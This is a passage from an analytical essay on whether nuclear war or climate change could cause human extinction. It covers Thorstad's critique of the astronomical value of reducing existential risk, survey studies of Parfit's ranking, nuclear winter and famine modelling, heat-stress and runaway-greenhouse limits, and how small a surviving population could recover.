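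Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that efforts to reduce existential risk have astronomical value. In his simple model, reducing this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*. If a century of human life is worth *v*, surviving this one is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and everything after it. Multiplying the two gives *fv*, which does not depend on the level of risk. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is therefore worth as much as halving a risk of 2 per cent, and eliminating this century's risk is worth just one century of human life. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a shorter version for an Oxford blog, Thorstad calls this "nothing to sneeze at, but hardly astronomical".

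If later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, reducing risk is worth less when the risk is high. Suppose the next century is worth *v*, the one after it 2*v*, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half as much as the present century if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 50 times as much if it is 0.2 per cent.

So people who are optimistic about survival should think extinction a greater loss than pessimists do. If Leslie's 70 per cent chance of surviving five centuries reflects a constant risk, the future is worth about 14 centuries in the simple model. Gott's figure of 99.75 per cent makes it worth about 2,000. Caves thinks humanity will probably last, so he has more reason than a pessimist to care whether a war leaves survivors.

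The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk of extinction will fall. Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Thorstad accepts that a later fall in risk could make a great difference if the perilous period is short. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts for 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

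Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. The argument for falling risk that he takes most seriously is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, people gain less from extra consumption as their societies grow richer, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties danger to consumption, while most pessimists fear new technology, and that it assumes societies will spend their resources in the best way.

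*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Thorstad's assumption of constant risk exaggerates the danger. Nuclear war can threaten humanity in every century, but some dangers arise only once. If people safely get through the arrival of machines more intelligent than they are, for instance, that risk may not return. The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, which its author admits is a subjective judgement.

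Even the lower figure restores Parfit's ranking in the least favourable case above, where rebuilding takes 1,000 years. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of the million-year future and a 95 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent per century. The difference between the two wars is then about 110 times the difference between peace and the first war. The two differences would be equal if the chance of the million-year future were roughly 1 in 2,600. Thorstad's argument greatly reduces the gap, but it reverses the ranking only for someone who is nearly certain that the risk will never fall.

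### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. They chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who gave the expected ranking, with no catastrophe as best and everyone dying as worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

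Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras; in another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future. In the last, they read that humanity would have a very long future, better than today in every way, unless everyone died. The table shows the percentage of participants with the expected ranking who judged the step from 80 per cent to everyone to be the greater one.

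| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | American sample (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and reminder versions support this in both countries, although the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample.

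The version with the very good future is harder to interpret because participants also learn that humanity recovers from the partial catastrophe. People who saw the basic version may have thought recovery unlikely, so they could have judged the first step to be greater without neglecting the future.

In a separate American sample of 183 people, 78 per cent called human extinction bad. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse. But when Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Many people may therefore reject or doubt the premise that it is a loss when possible people never live, even when reminded how many there could be.

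*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found similar attitudes in the United States and China, though it did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In three surveys, 66 to 70 per cent of participants said extinction within the next century would be bad, and 21 to 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad. Their strongest reasons for calling it bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

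Americans nevertheless ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight social priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Coleman and colleagues then gave some participants a short course in reasoning with expected value, but it did not change how they ranked preventing extinction.

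## Whether nuclear war could kill everyone

Caves's first premise is that a nuclear war would leave survivors. Explosions alone could not kill eight billion people, since there are too few weapons and people live in too many places. The greater danger is nuclear winter. If soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, harvests could fail for years.

### Blast, fire and fallout

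The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons and burned about 13 square kilometres, according to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020). If the burned area grows in proportion to the yield, a 100-kiloton weapon would burn about 87 square kilometres, and 4,400 of them would burn about 380,000. That is roughly the area of Japan, or a quarter of one per cent of the Earth's land, but it could still include most of the big cities in the countries at war. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a war on this scale would directly kill 360 million people.

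Fallout, the radioactive material that comes down after a nuclear explosion, spreads further. But CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, estimates that fallout would kill only about a tenth as many people as the explosions.

The dose also falls steeply with distance. British researchers simulated a war on the border between Russia and Ukraine with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. According to a summary on the Russian website takoekino.pro, dangerous radiation occurred only in the war zone during the first 48 hours. People in the worst-affected distant countries received at most 0.9 millisieverts over 50 years, less than most people get from natural sources in one year. A war with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons would have nearly 300 times the explosive yield. Scaling up the dose to match gives about 260 millisieverts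 over 50 years, which would cause extra cancers but is far below the several thousand that kill people quickly. The calculation is crude, because weapons that explode near the ground make much more fallout than those that explode high up, but it leaves a wide margin for error.

### Soot and cold

Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. The stratosphere has no rain and mixes little with the air below, so soot there stays up for years, according to *Public health and nuclear winter*. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, and the warmed air carries them higher. Smoke from the Canadian wildfires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 rose this way and lasted for months. Those fires put at most 0.02 teragrams (a teragram is a million tonnes) of soot into the stratosphere. Studies of a war between India and Pakistan usually assume 5 teragrams, at least 250 times as much,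 and studies of a war between the United States and Russia assume 150.

In the simulations that Xia and colleagues used, 5 teragrams of soot cool the world's croplands by up to 1.5°C and 150 teragrams cool them by up to 14.8°C. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age. The cooling peaks within two years, and some of it lasts for more than a decade.

Soot also heats the upper atmosphere, which speeds up the destruction of ozone and lets more ultraviolet light through. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that this would cause thousands of extra deaths even after a war between India and Pakistan. Far more people would die of hunger, although ultraviolet light could also damage crops.

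### Famine

Xia and colleagues put the simulated weather into a crop model covering maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and used a second model for sea fish. They then estimated how many people each country could feed once it had used up its stored food. They counted everyone else as at risk of starving.

| War | Soot (teragrams) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year two |
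|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
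| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last war also includes attacks on China. Calories from the four crops fall by 7 per cent in the smallest scenario, by up to half with 47 teragrams of soot and by around 90 per cent with 150. All the figures use the 2010 population of the countries studied, which was 6.7 billion. The largest war leaves four in five of those people without food.

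These results assume that all international trade in food stops and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, move to warmer land or build greenhouses. They also assume that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and gives the others nothing, which would be brutal but would limit deaths. In the version shown in the table, people eat half of the grain that would have gone to animals, and livestock get the rest.

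The assumption about trade matters most in the smallest war. In the same model, ending trade in 2010 without any war would have left about 5 per cent of people, some 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5-teragram scenario, where people eat some of the grain normally fed to livestock. So the model does not show that the cold from a small war would by itself starve 255 million people.

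Trade could help much less after the largest war, which would put 150 teragrams of soot into the atmosphere. The average person in 2010 had about 2,300 calories a day after waste, and this war would cut that by 77 per cent, to a little over 500. Even if the world shared its food perfectly, it could keep only about a quarter of the population alive.

Xia and colleagues also left out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would make the famine worse. It is hard to say whether these omissions outweigh their assumption that farmers would not adapt.

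### How much soot would rise

Scientists disagree most about an earlier step, the fires. Robock and colleagues argued in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities would cool the world for years. Michael Mills and colleagues later modelled the same war. They put 5 teragrams of soot directly into their climate model, at heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres, without simulating the fires. In the model, most of the soot reached the stratosphere within weeks, and average surface temperatures fell to their lowest in 1,000 years.

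Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). The fires produced about 3.7 teragrams of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. The cooling was much smaller than in the earlier studies and was statistically significant for only five years. When they put 5 teragrams of soot at the greater height, they got results similar to those of the earlier studies. The two groups therefore largely agree about what soot does at that height, but disagree about what burns and how high the smoke rises.

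Robock and colleagues replied that Reisner's team had simulated a fire in the wrong kind of place. The team modelled a suburb of Atlanta, partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. According to Hess, Robock calculated that the suburb had at most 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimetre, while a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single rising column, needs about 4. The simulated air was dry, so the smoke got no lift from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, although the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. Reisner and colleagues responded with new simulations that had enough fuel for a firestorm, but these did not settle the dispute.

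A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), suggests that each side may be right, depending on the target. According to ZME Science, the study found that the same 100 bombs would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C if they burned dense city centres, but have little or no effect if they burned suburbs.

Robock's objections show that the Los Alamos fires were too weak to represent a dense city, not that 5 teragrams is the right figure.

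 Measurements of smoke from burning buildings, which would help to settle it, do not yet exist, as Toon points out.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in doubting it, because a first strike makes less sense if its smoke would starve the attacker. This is a good reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence about how high the soot would rise.

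The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by Congress, came closest to such a check, but the committee ran no models of its own and largely avoided choosing between the two camps. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step and is greatest for the fires, their emissions and society's response, so nobody can yet calculate precise outcomes for a given war. The largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia's, because the committee assumed that countries would use about half their arsenals. It also expected military planners to aim mostly at targets outside cities, which would produce less soot.

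If the critics are largely right and only about a tenth of the 150 teragrams would reach the stratosphere, the famine would resemble the one in the 16-teragram scenario, with around 900 million people short of food instead of 5.3 billion. Far fewer people would die, but there would be survivors in either case.

A United Nations scientific panel is due to report more evidence in 2027. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes the panel's work as still under way in November 2026.

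### Why the severe cases leave people alive

In Xia's model, even the war that produces 150 teragrams of soot leaves enough food for about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people. After subtracting everyone the explosions kill, about a billion people remain.

Many of the survivors live far from the war. Russia, China and the United States lose about 99 per cent of their food supply, but India, which nobody attacks in this scenario, keeps about a third, enough for several hundred million people. Australia does better than almost anywhere else. It depends heavily on wheat, and its spring wheat harvest either grows or shrinks only slightly in the model, because cooler weather suits the crop there.

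New Zealand's crops would yield about 92 per cent of normal with 5 teragrams of soot and 39 per cent with 150, according to figures that Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson use in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* (2025). Their text gives the two figures in the opposite order, evidently by mistake. They studied how far a medium-sized New Zealand city could feed itself from land in and around it. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* covers the whole country and assumes that all foreign trade ends. It does not count the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export, which would help for a while.

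The sea would keep producing food too. Wild-caught sea fish supply only 0.5 per cent of the world's calories, but that is enough to feed more than 30 million people. In the 150-teragram scenario, the growth of the plankton that fish depend on falls by 37 per cent, far less than the harvest on land falls.

Stored food could also feed a small group of survivors for a long time. Suppose the world holds enough to feed eight billion people for four months. The same calories would feed ten million people for more than 250 years. Much of the food would spoil or be in the wrong place, but the cold would last only about a decade, so the survivors would need only a small fraction of it.

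People could also make food that needs little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria that live on methane. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for the 150-teragram case, but whether people could produce the foods depends on how much industry, energy and trade survived. Feeding billions this way would be very hard, but preventing extinction requires feeding only a few thousand people in a place where they can go on having children.

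### The case for extinction

Toon says that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone, and that deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could approach the world's population. He compares the effects to those of the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago and wiped out about 75 per cent of known species, though he calls that event more extreme. The comparison is worrying because large land animals fared especially badly. But people have ways of getting food that dinosaurs lacked, such as stored grain, fishing boats and heated greenhouses.

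A better objection is that Caves was asked about 500 years, six times as long as nuclear weapons have existed. The number of warheads has fallen from about 65,000 to under 13,000, according to Superinteressante's *O que é inverno nuclear?*, but Toon notes that stockpiles are growing again. A future war could involve many more weapons than any war in the table, and a state could build bombs to spread as much fallout as possible.

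Using more weapons would make the cold worse only up to a point. The National Academies report notes that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. The world's cities also contain a limited amount of material to burn. But the loss of sunlight might level off only when it is already too dark for crops to grow.

War could also combine with other disasters. Australia and New Zealand could grow food after a northern war, but they might run out of imported fuel, fertiliser and medicines. Xia and colleagues expect refugees to head for both countries, and some could bring disease. A government facing defeat might release a biological weapon, which could reach places that had escaped the cold. If countries use only half their weapons, as the National Academies report assumes, they could use the rest in a second war, possibly for control of the places that still have food.

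Finally, the models could be wrong in ways that affect every refuge at once. For fewer than 5,000 people to survive, Xia's estimate of survivors would have to be about 270,000 times too high. An ordinary error in crop yields could not make it that wrong, but a mistake about frost or darkness might, because it would apply everywhere. Mills, Reisner and Xia all relied on versions of the same climate model, and Xia had only one simulation for each war above 5 teragrams. The National Academies report adds that researchers have rarely studied sudden cooling, and that soot and ice could even set off long-lasting ice-age conditions. These would begin within a year, unlike the ice ages humans have lived through.

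Committee members presenting that report urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That is sensible advice for anyone planning for a likely war, but the risk of extinction depends on the extreme cases, which are also the least researched.

### How far the first premise holds

A nuclear war fought with today's arsenals would very probably leave survivors. In the most pessimistic of the detailed famine estimates, about a billion people survive, and the Los Alamos results suggest that estimate is too pessimistic. RAND concluded in 2025 that even a full exchange would probably not cause extinction, and Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next century at about 1 in 1,000.

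Nuclear war could still cause extinction. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the models badly understate the effects of a large war, and a 1 in 20 chance that nobody survives if they do. The chance that the war kills everyone is then at least 1 in 2,000. Both numbers are guesses, but a person would need great confidence in untested models to put the risk as low as one in a million.

A small risk per war also adds up over several wars. If each large war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, five of them in 500 years would add about 1 in 200 to the risk of extinction. If larger arsenals or combined disasters raised the chance to 1 in 20 per war, five wars would add more than 1 in 5. His first premise is therefore well supported for a war in the near future, but over five centuries it also depends on what weapons people build.

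## Whether climate change could kill everyone

Caves's second premise is that an ecological disaster would leave survivors. Warnings about climate change often conflate three claims: that it will kill many people, that it could bring down civilisation, and that it could end the species.

Heatwaves in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010 killed tens of thousands of people. Climate change will also damage harvests. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the four largest maize-growing regions a 7 per cent chance in any year of losing more than a tenth of their crop at 2°C of warming, and an 86 per cent chance at 4°C. Losses of that size could starve many people, but they are far smaller than the 90 per cent fall projected for the worst nuclear famine.

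Evidence for the second claim is less direct. Kemp and colleagues point out that changes in climate contributed to the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies. But most of those changes were regional, and none of those societies had global trade or modern transport to bring in food. Nobody has a tested model for estimating the probability of worldwide collapse from a given rise in temperature.

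For the third claim to be true, climate change would have to make the whole planet uninhabitable, or help something else to kill everyone.

### How hot it could get

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. The United Nations Environment Programme projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and 2.1°C if countries meet all their pledges and net-zero targets, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that follows government policies, projects 2.7°C and 1.9°C for similar cases, according to LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*.

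These are central estimates, and the climate could respond more strongly. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Kemp and colleagues give an 18 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. That is a pessimistic reading, since the total chance of a value above or below the likely range is at most about a third. But *Interplay between climate and carbon cycle feedbacks could substantially enhance future warming* (Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues, 2025) describes the uncertainty as very large.

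Emissions are the other unknown. For years, many of the most alarming studies used a scenario called RCP8.5, later updated as SSP5-8.5, in which emissions rise steeply throughout the century. Climate modellers dropped it from their new set of scenarios in 2026. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, quotes the modellers' judgement that such high emissions "have become implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the new high scenario, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*.

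The question put to Caves covered 500 years, but most climate projections stop at 2100, after the first 84. On current policies, the temperature would still be rising then. According to the UN report, every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. By that rule, which is only a rough guide so far ahead, two more centuries of emissions at that level after 2100 would add another 4°C, bringing the total to nearly 7°C.

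*An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) cites a higher estimate, in which burning all available fossil fuels could cause 2.75 doublings of atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2300. That would eventually cause about 8°C of warming if each doubling adds 3°C, and 12°C if each adds 4.5°C. People would have to keep burning coal, oil and gas for centuries even as the alternatives became cheaper, which seems unlikely. But thawing permafrost and drying forests could release more carbon even after people had cut their own emissions. Kaufhold and colleagues looked a thousand years ahead and concluded that nobody can rule out significant warming even with intermediate emissions.

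### A runaway greenhouse

Climate change would kill everyone if it caused a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate and nothing survives. Venus probably went through one. The climate scientist James Hansen wrote in 2009 that burning all the world's fossil fuels, including tar sands and tar shale, would make a runaway greenhouse on Earth "a dead certainty".

*The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains why carbon dioxide emissions are very unlikely to cause runaway warming. The Earth absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre and must send the same amount of heat back to space. Carbon dioxide makes it harder for heat to escape, so the surface warms until 239 watts get out again. A warmer surface also puts more water vapour into the air, which traps more heat, but this ordinary feedback does not run away.

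A true runaway begins when the atmosphere holds so much water vapour that heat can escape to space only from a layer high above the ground. That layer stays at about the same temperature however hot the surface gets, which limits how fast the planet can lose heat. Calculations put the limit at roughly 290 to 310 watts per square metre. If the planet absorbed more sunlight than that, it would keep heating up until the surface reached about 1,100°C, when the ground would glow at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.

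Carbon dioxide does not increase incoming sunlight, so the planet still has to shed only about 239 watts per square metre, well below the limit. In the models that Goldblatt and Watson review, even carbon dioxide weighing 100 times as much as the present atmosphere does not start a runaway greenhouse effect. The brightening sun will start one in around two billion years.

Earth would absorb more sunlight if it were darker, but it would have to absorb about 45 more watts per square metre to reach even a low estimate of the runaway greenhouse limit. Removing every low cloud would add 25, and turning all land into ocean would add 5. Goldblatt and Watson still don't rule out a runaway completely, because scientists have a poor understanding of clouds and humidity in very hot, steamy air.

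They take more seriously a "moist greenhouse", a stable climate much hotter than ours, in which water vapour reaches the stratosphere and could destroy the ozone layer. In an earlier model, this happened only above 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 430 today. If the 2.75 doublings start from the pre-industrial level of 280, burning all the available fossil fuels would raise the level to about 1,900. Other greenhouse gases or a loss of clouds could add to the warming, so the margin is less certain than these figures suggest.

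### Heat that people can't survive

Much less warming would make parts of the world too hot for the human body. The usual measure of such heat is wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. Evaporation cools the cloth, as sweat cools skin. In dry air the reading is far below the ordinary temperature, but in completely humid air the two are equal, because no water evaporates.

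A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it through skin that is normally no warmer than 35°C. Sherwood and Huber argue that if the wet-bulb temperature stays above 35°C, even a fit, acclimatised person can't lose this heat and eventually dies of overheating.

"An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress" found that between 1999 and 2008 the wet-bulb temperature never exceeded 31°C anywhere, and that the most common yearly peak was 26 to 27°C. In its climate model, the peaks rise by only 0.75°C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the world. The hottest places would need a rise of about 5°C to pass the 35°C limit, which means nearly 7°C of global warming. A typical place would need a rise of 8.5°C, which means 11 to 12°C of global warming, and most people today live in places that would then be too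 hot. The global warming figures are measured from the climate of 1999 to 2008, so the warming since pre-industrial times would be somewhat greater.

Later research puts the limit lower. The 35°C wet-bulb limit applies to someone unclothed, wet, at rest, in the shade and in gale-force wind. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (2023) accounts for age, sun and how the body cools itself. Its limits range from 25.8 to 34.1°C for young adults and from 21.9 to 33.7°C for older ones. The lowest values are for hot, dry conditions, where people can't sweat fast enough to benefit fully from the dry air. *The existential risk space of climate change* (2022) notes that people died in the European and Russian heatwaves at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C.

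Dangerous heat could also arrive sooner than Sherwood and Huber thought. Weather records now include a few exceptional wet-bulb temperatures above 35°C. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* (2023) reports that more detailed climate models project such heat in the Persian Gulf and South Asia at 3 to 4°C of global warming, though not every year. Warming could reach that level this century, and a very large number of people live in the region.

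These revisions greatly increase the number of people who might die, but whether everyone would die depends on conditions in the coolest places people could reach. Sherwood and Huber estimate that 10°C of warming would make nearly half of today's habitable land uninhabitable. The safest remaining land would be high up or far from the equator. Even Siberia would have summer peaks worse than any in today's tropics, and under the lower limits some of those peaks could kill. But people could shelter in cellars or cooled rooms until the heatwaves passed.

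*Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* (2020) points out that a single temperature limit can overstate the danger because people use technology to live in harsh climates. Sherwood and Huber reply that billions of people could not afford air conditioning, and that power cuts would become deadly. They are probably right, but a population needs only a few thousand people to survive. Mammals also survived a period more than 50 million years ago when the world was perhaps 10°C warmer than now.

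Rising seas would leave even more land habitable. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which 6 to 9°C of warming starts a slow loss of ice in East Antarctica that could eventually raise the sea by more than 40 metres. That would flood many of the world's largest cities, but most land would stay dry and people would have centuries to move.

### The case in *Climate Endgame*

Kemp and colleagues think that looking only at direct routes misses most of the danger. They say researchers have hardly studied whether climate change could cause extinction, though they do not claim that it probably will. They call warming of 3°C or more by 2100 extreme, and say that IPCC reports cover such temperatures less than their likelihood warrants. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health in one review, only 189 discussed more extreme effects on health or wider crises such as famine, conflict and migration.

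Kemp and colleagues are also concerned about surprises in the climate itself. In one set of simulations, rising carbon dioxide breaks up the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean, which adds about 8°C of warming. In a world already 2.8°C warmer, this would bring total warming close to the level at which Sherwood and Huber expect the places where most people now live to be too hot. Kemp and colleagues describe such feedbacks as largely speculative.

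Most of their argument concerns how people would react. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070. Only about 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Many of these future hot areas are in countries with already fragile governments, and some of those countries have nuclear weapons. Failed harvests could raise food prices, push people across borders and help start wars, and each crisis would leave governments less able to deal with the next.

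This case is weaker now that the highest emissions scenario has been retired. Kemp and colleagues wrote that this scenario matched cumulative emissions to date better than any other, and they used it for some of their maps of future heat. Their wider complaint still holds, because warming of 3°C is only slightly above the central estimate for current policies.

Their argument from the distant past is less convincing. They note that climate change played a role in all five great mass extinctions, and that carbon is now entering the air at unprecedented speed. But many species survived each of those events, and few animals have ever lived in as many climates or eaten as many foods as people do. Warming also gives people decades to adapt or move, while the cold after a nuclear war would peak within two years.

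A third reply is that a chain of crises might well bring down many states without causing extinction. Extinction would also require something that killed the survivors, including those in remote places that depend little on trade, and drought or bankruptcy can't do that. Kemp and colleagues expect failures to begin in particular regions and spread from there, but they acknowledge that global trade can cushion a local shock, though it can also transmit one.

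### Climate change as a contributor to other threats

A war or a disease could supply that final step, so climate change might contribute to extinction without being the direct cause. How much it contributes depends mainly on how likely the war or disease is to kill everyone. Suppose climate change raises the chance of a large nuclear war within 500 years from 50 to 60 per cent. If such a war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, this adds only 1 in 10,000 to the risk of extinction. If climate change instead makes the release of an engineered disease ten percentage points more likely, and the disease has a 1 in 20 chance of killing everyone, this adds 1 in 200.

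Climate change could also make another disaster harder to survive, which Kemp and colleagues call a latent risk. If climate change raised the chance that the war killed everyone from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, without making the war any more likely, it would add about 1 in 220 to the risk of extinction.

One way this could happen is through an attempt to limit warming. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, but they would have to keep replacing them. If a war stopped the spraying, the survivors could face years of cold from the war's soot, followed by a sudden return of all the warming the particles had offset. Kemp and colleagues consider such an abrupt rebound the largest danger of these schemes.

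Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, but the calculation shows that someone who thinks every other threat is small should also think climate change adds little to the risk of extinction, unless it makes those threats much deadlier. Caves thinks the other threats are small. Someone who fears engineered diseases has much more reason to worry about how people might use them in a hotter, poorer world.

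### Biodiversity and the second premise

Caves spoke of ecological catastrophe in general, which also includes the loss of species and habitats. Losing pollinators would reduce harvests of many fruits and vegetables, but wheat, rice and maize don't need insects to pollinate them. Damage to soils and fisheries could cause famines, and the death of forests would add carbon to the air. Large parts of the ocean lost their oxygen in some earlier mass extinctions, and Kemp and colleagues warn that oxygen loss could worsen again in the longer term. Together, these changes could greatly reduce the number of people the Earth can support. To kill everyone, they would have to destroy every combination of crops, animals and wild foods that could feed a few thousand people anywhere.

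The second premise is therefore strong as a claim about what ecological damage can do by itself. The physics is strong evidence against a runaway greenhouse, and even 10°C of warming would leave large areas where people could live. The main weakness is that an unknown feedback, especially one involving clouds, could emerge in a climate hotter than any that scientists have observed. But Caves's argument also requires that some people survive the conflicts and diseases that a damaged world makes more likely, and climate models can't predict whether anyone would.

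## Whether survivors would recover

Bostrom and Ord judge whether a catastrophe was existential by whether the survivors recover, and Parfit's ranking of the two wars also depends on recovery. A failure to recover can also end in extinction. If a war left a million people whose descendants dwindled and died out two centuries later, Caves would be wrong about humanity's survival, even though he had been right that the war would leave survivors.

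Wiblin and Harris (2021) suggest in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that Rodriguez may have spent more time than anyone else on whether survivors would recover. She asked whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within decades, in an analysis she calls a first step. She also asked whether industry would return, in a rougher draft from 2019 and 2020, and has since warned that parts of that draft are probably wrong.

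### How few people would be enough

The world has about 8.2 billion people. The table shows how many would survive three levels of mortality, and how long their descendants would take to reach 8.2 billion again at different growth rates.

| Share killed | Survivors | Years at 2.2% a year | Years at about 1% a year | Years at 0.045% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | 106 | 240 | 5,100 |
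| 99% | 82 million | 212 | 480 | 10,200 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 423 | 960 | 20,500 |

The world's population grew fastest in the 1960s, at 2.2 per cent a year. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez says that a farming society could make up a 90 per cent loss in about 240 years, which implies growth of nearly 1 per cent a year. That looks optimistic, because the population grew by an average of only 0.045 per cent a year between 8000 BC and 1750, from perhaps 10 million to about 800 million. Survivors would probably beat that average at first, because they would have plenty of good land and would know about germs. If they only matched it, 820,000 people would grow to about a million in 500 years.

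A minimum viable population is the smallest that is likely to last. One danger for small populations is inbreeding. Most people carry some faulty genes, which usually do no harm because a working copy from the other parent makes up for them. A child of relatives is more likely to inherit the same faulty copy from both parents. In the standard model, a population with *N* breeding adults loses 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variety each generation. A population that stayed at ten breeding adults would keep only 36 per cent of its original variety after 20 generations, or about 500 years. With 500 breeding adults, it would keep 98 per cent.

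The other danger is that a small group could die out by chance. If a group's next generation consists of five children, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five are the same sex. With 20 children, the chance is about 1 in 500,000. Bad harvests and storms are also more dangerous to small groups, because a single one can kill everybody.

Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. The lower figure seems to come from the economist Robin Hanson, who chose 100 as a reference point because groups of about 70 people appear to have colonised Polynesia and the New World. But settlers who died out left no descendants for geneticists to study, so the known cases are all successes. Rodriguez also notes that the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but their numbers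 still grew quickly. This is good evidence that inbreeding need not be fatal, but weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone, because the founders lived among much larger populations.

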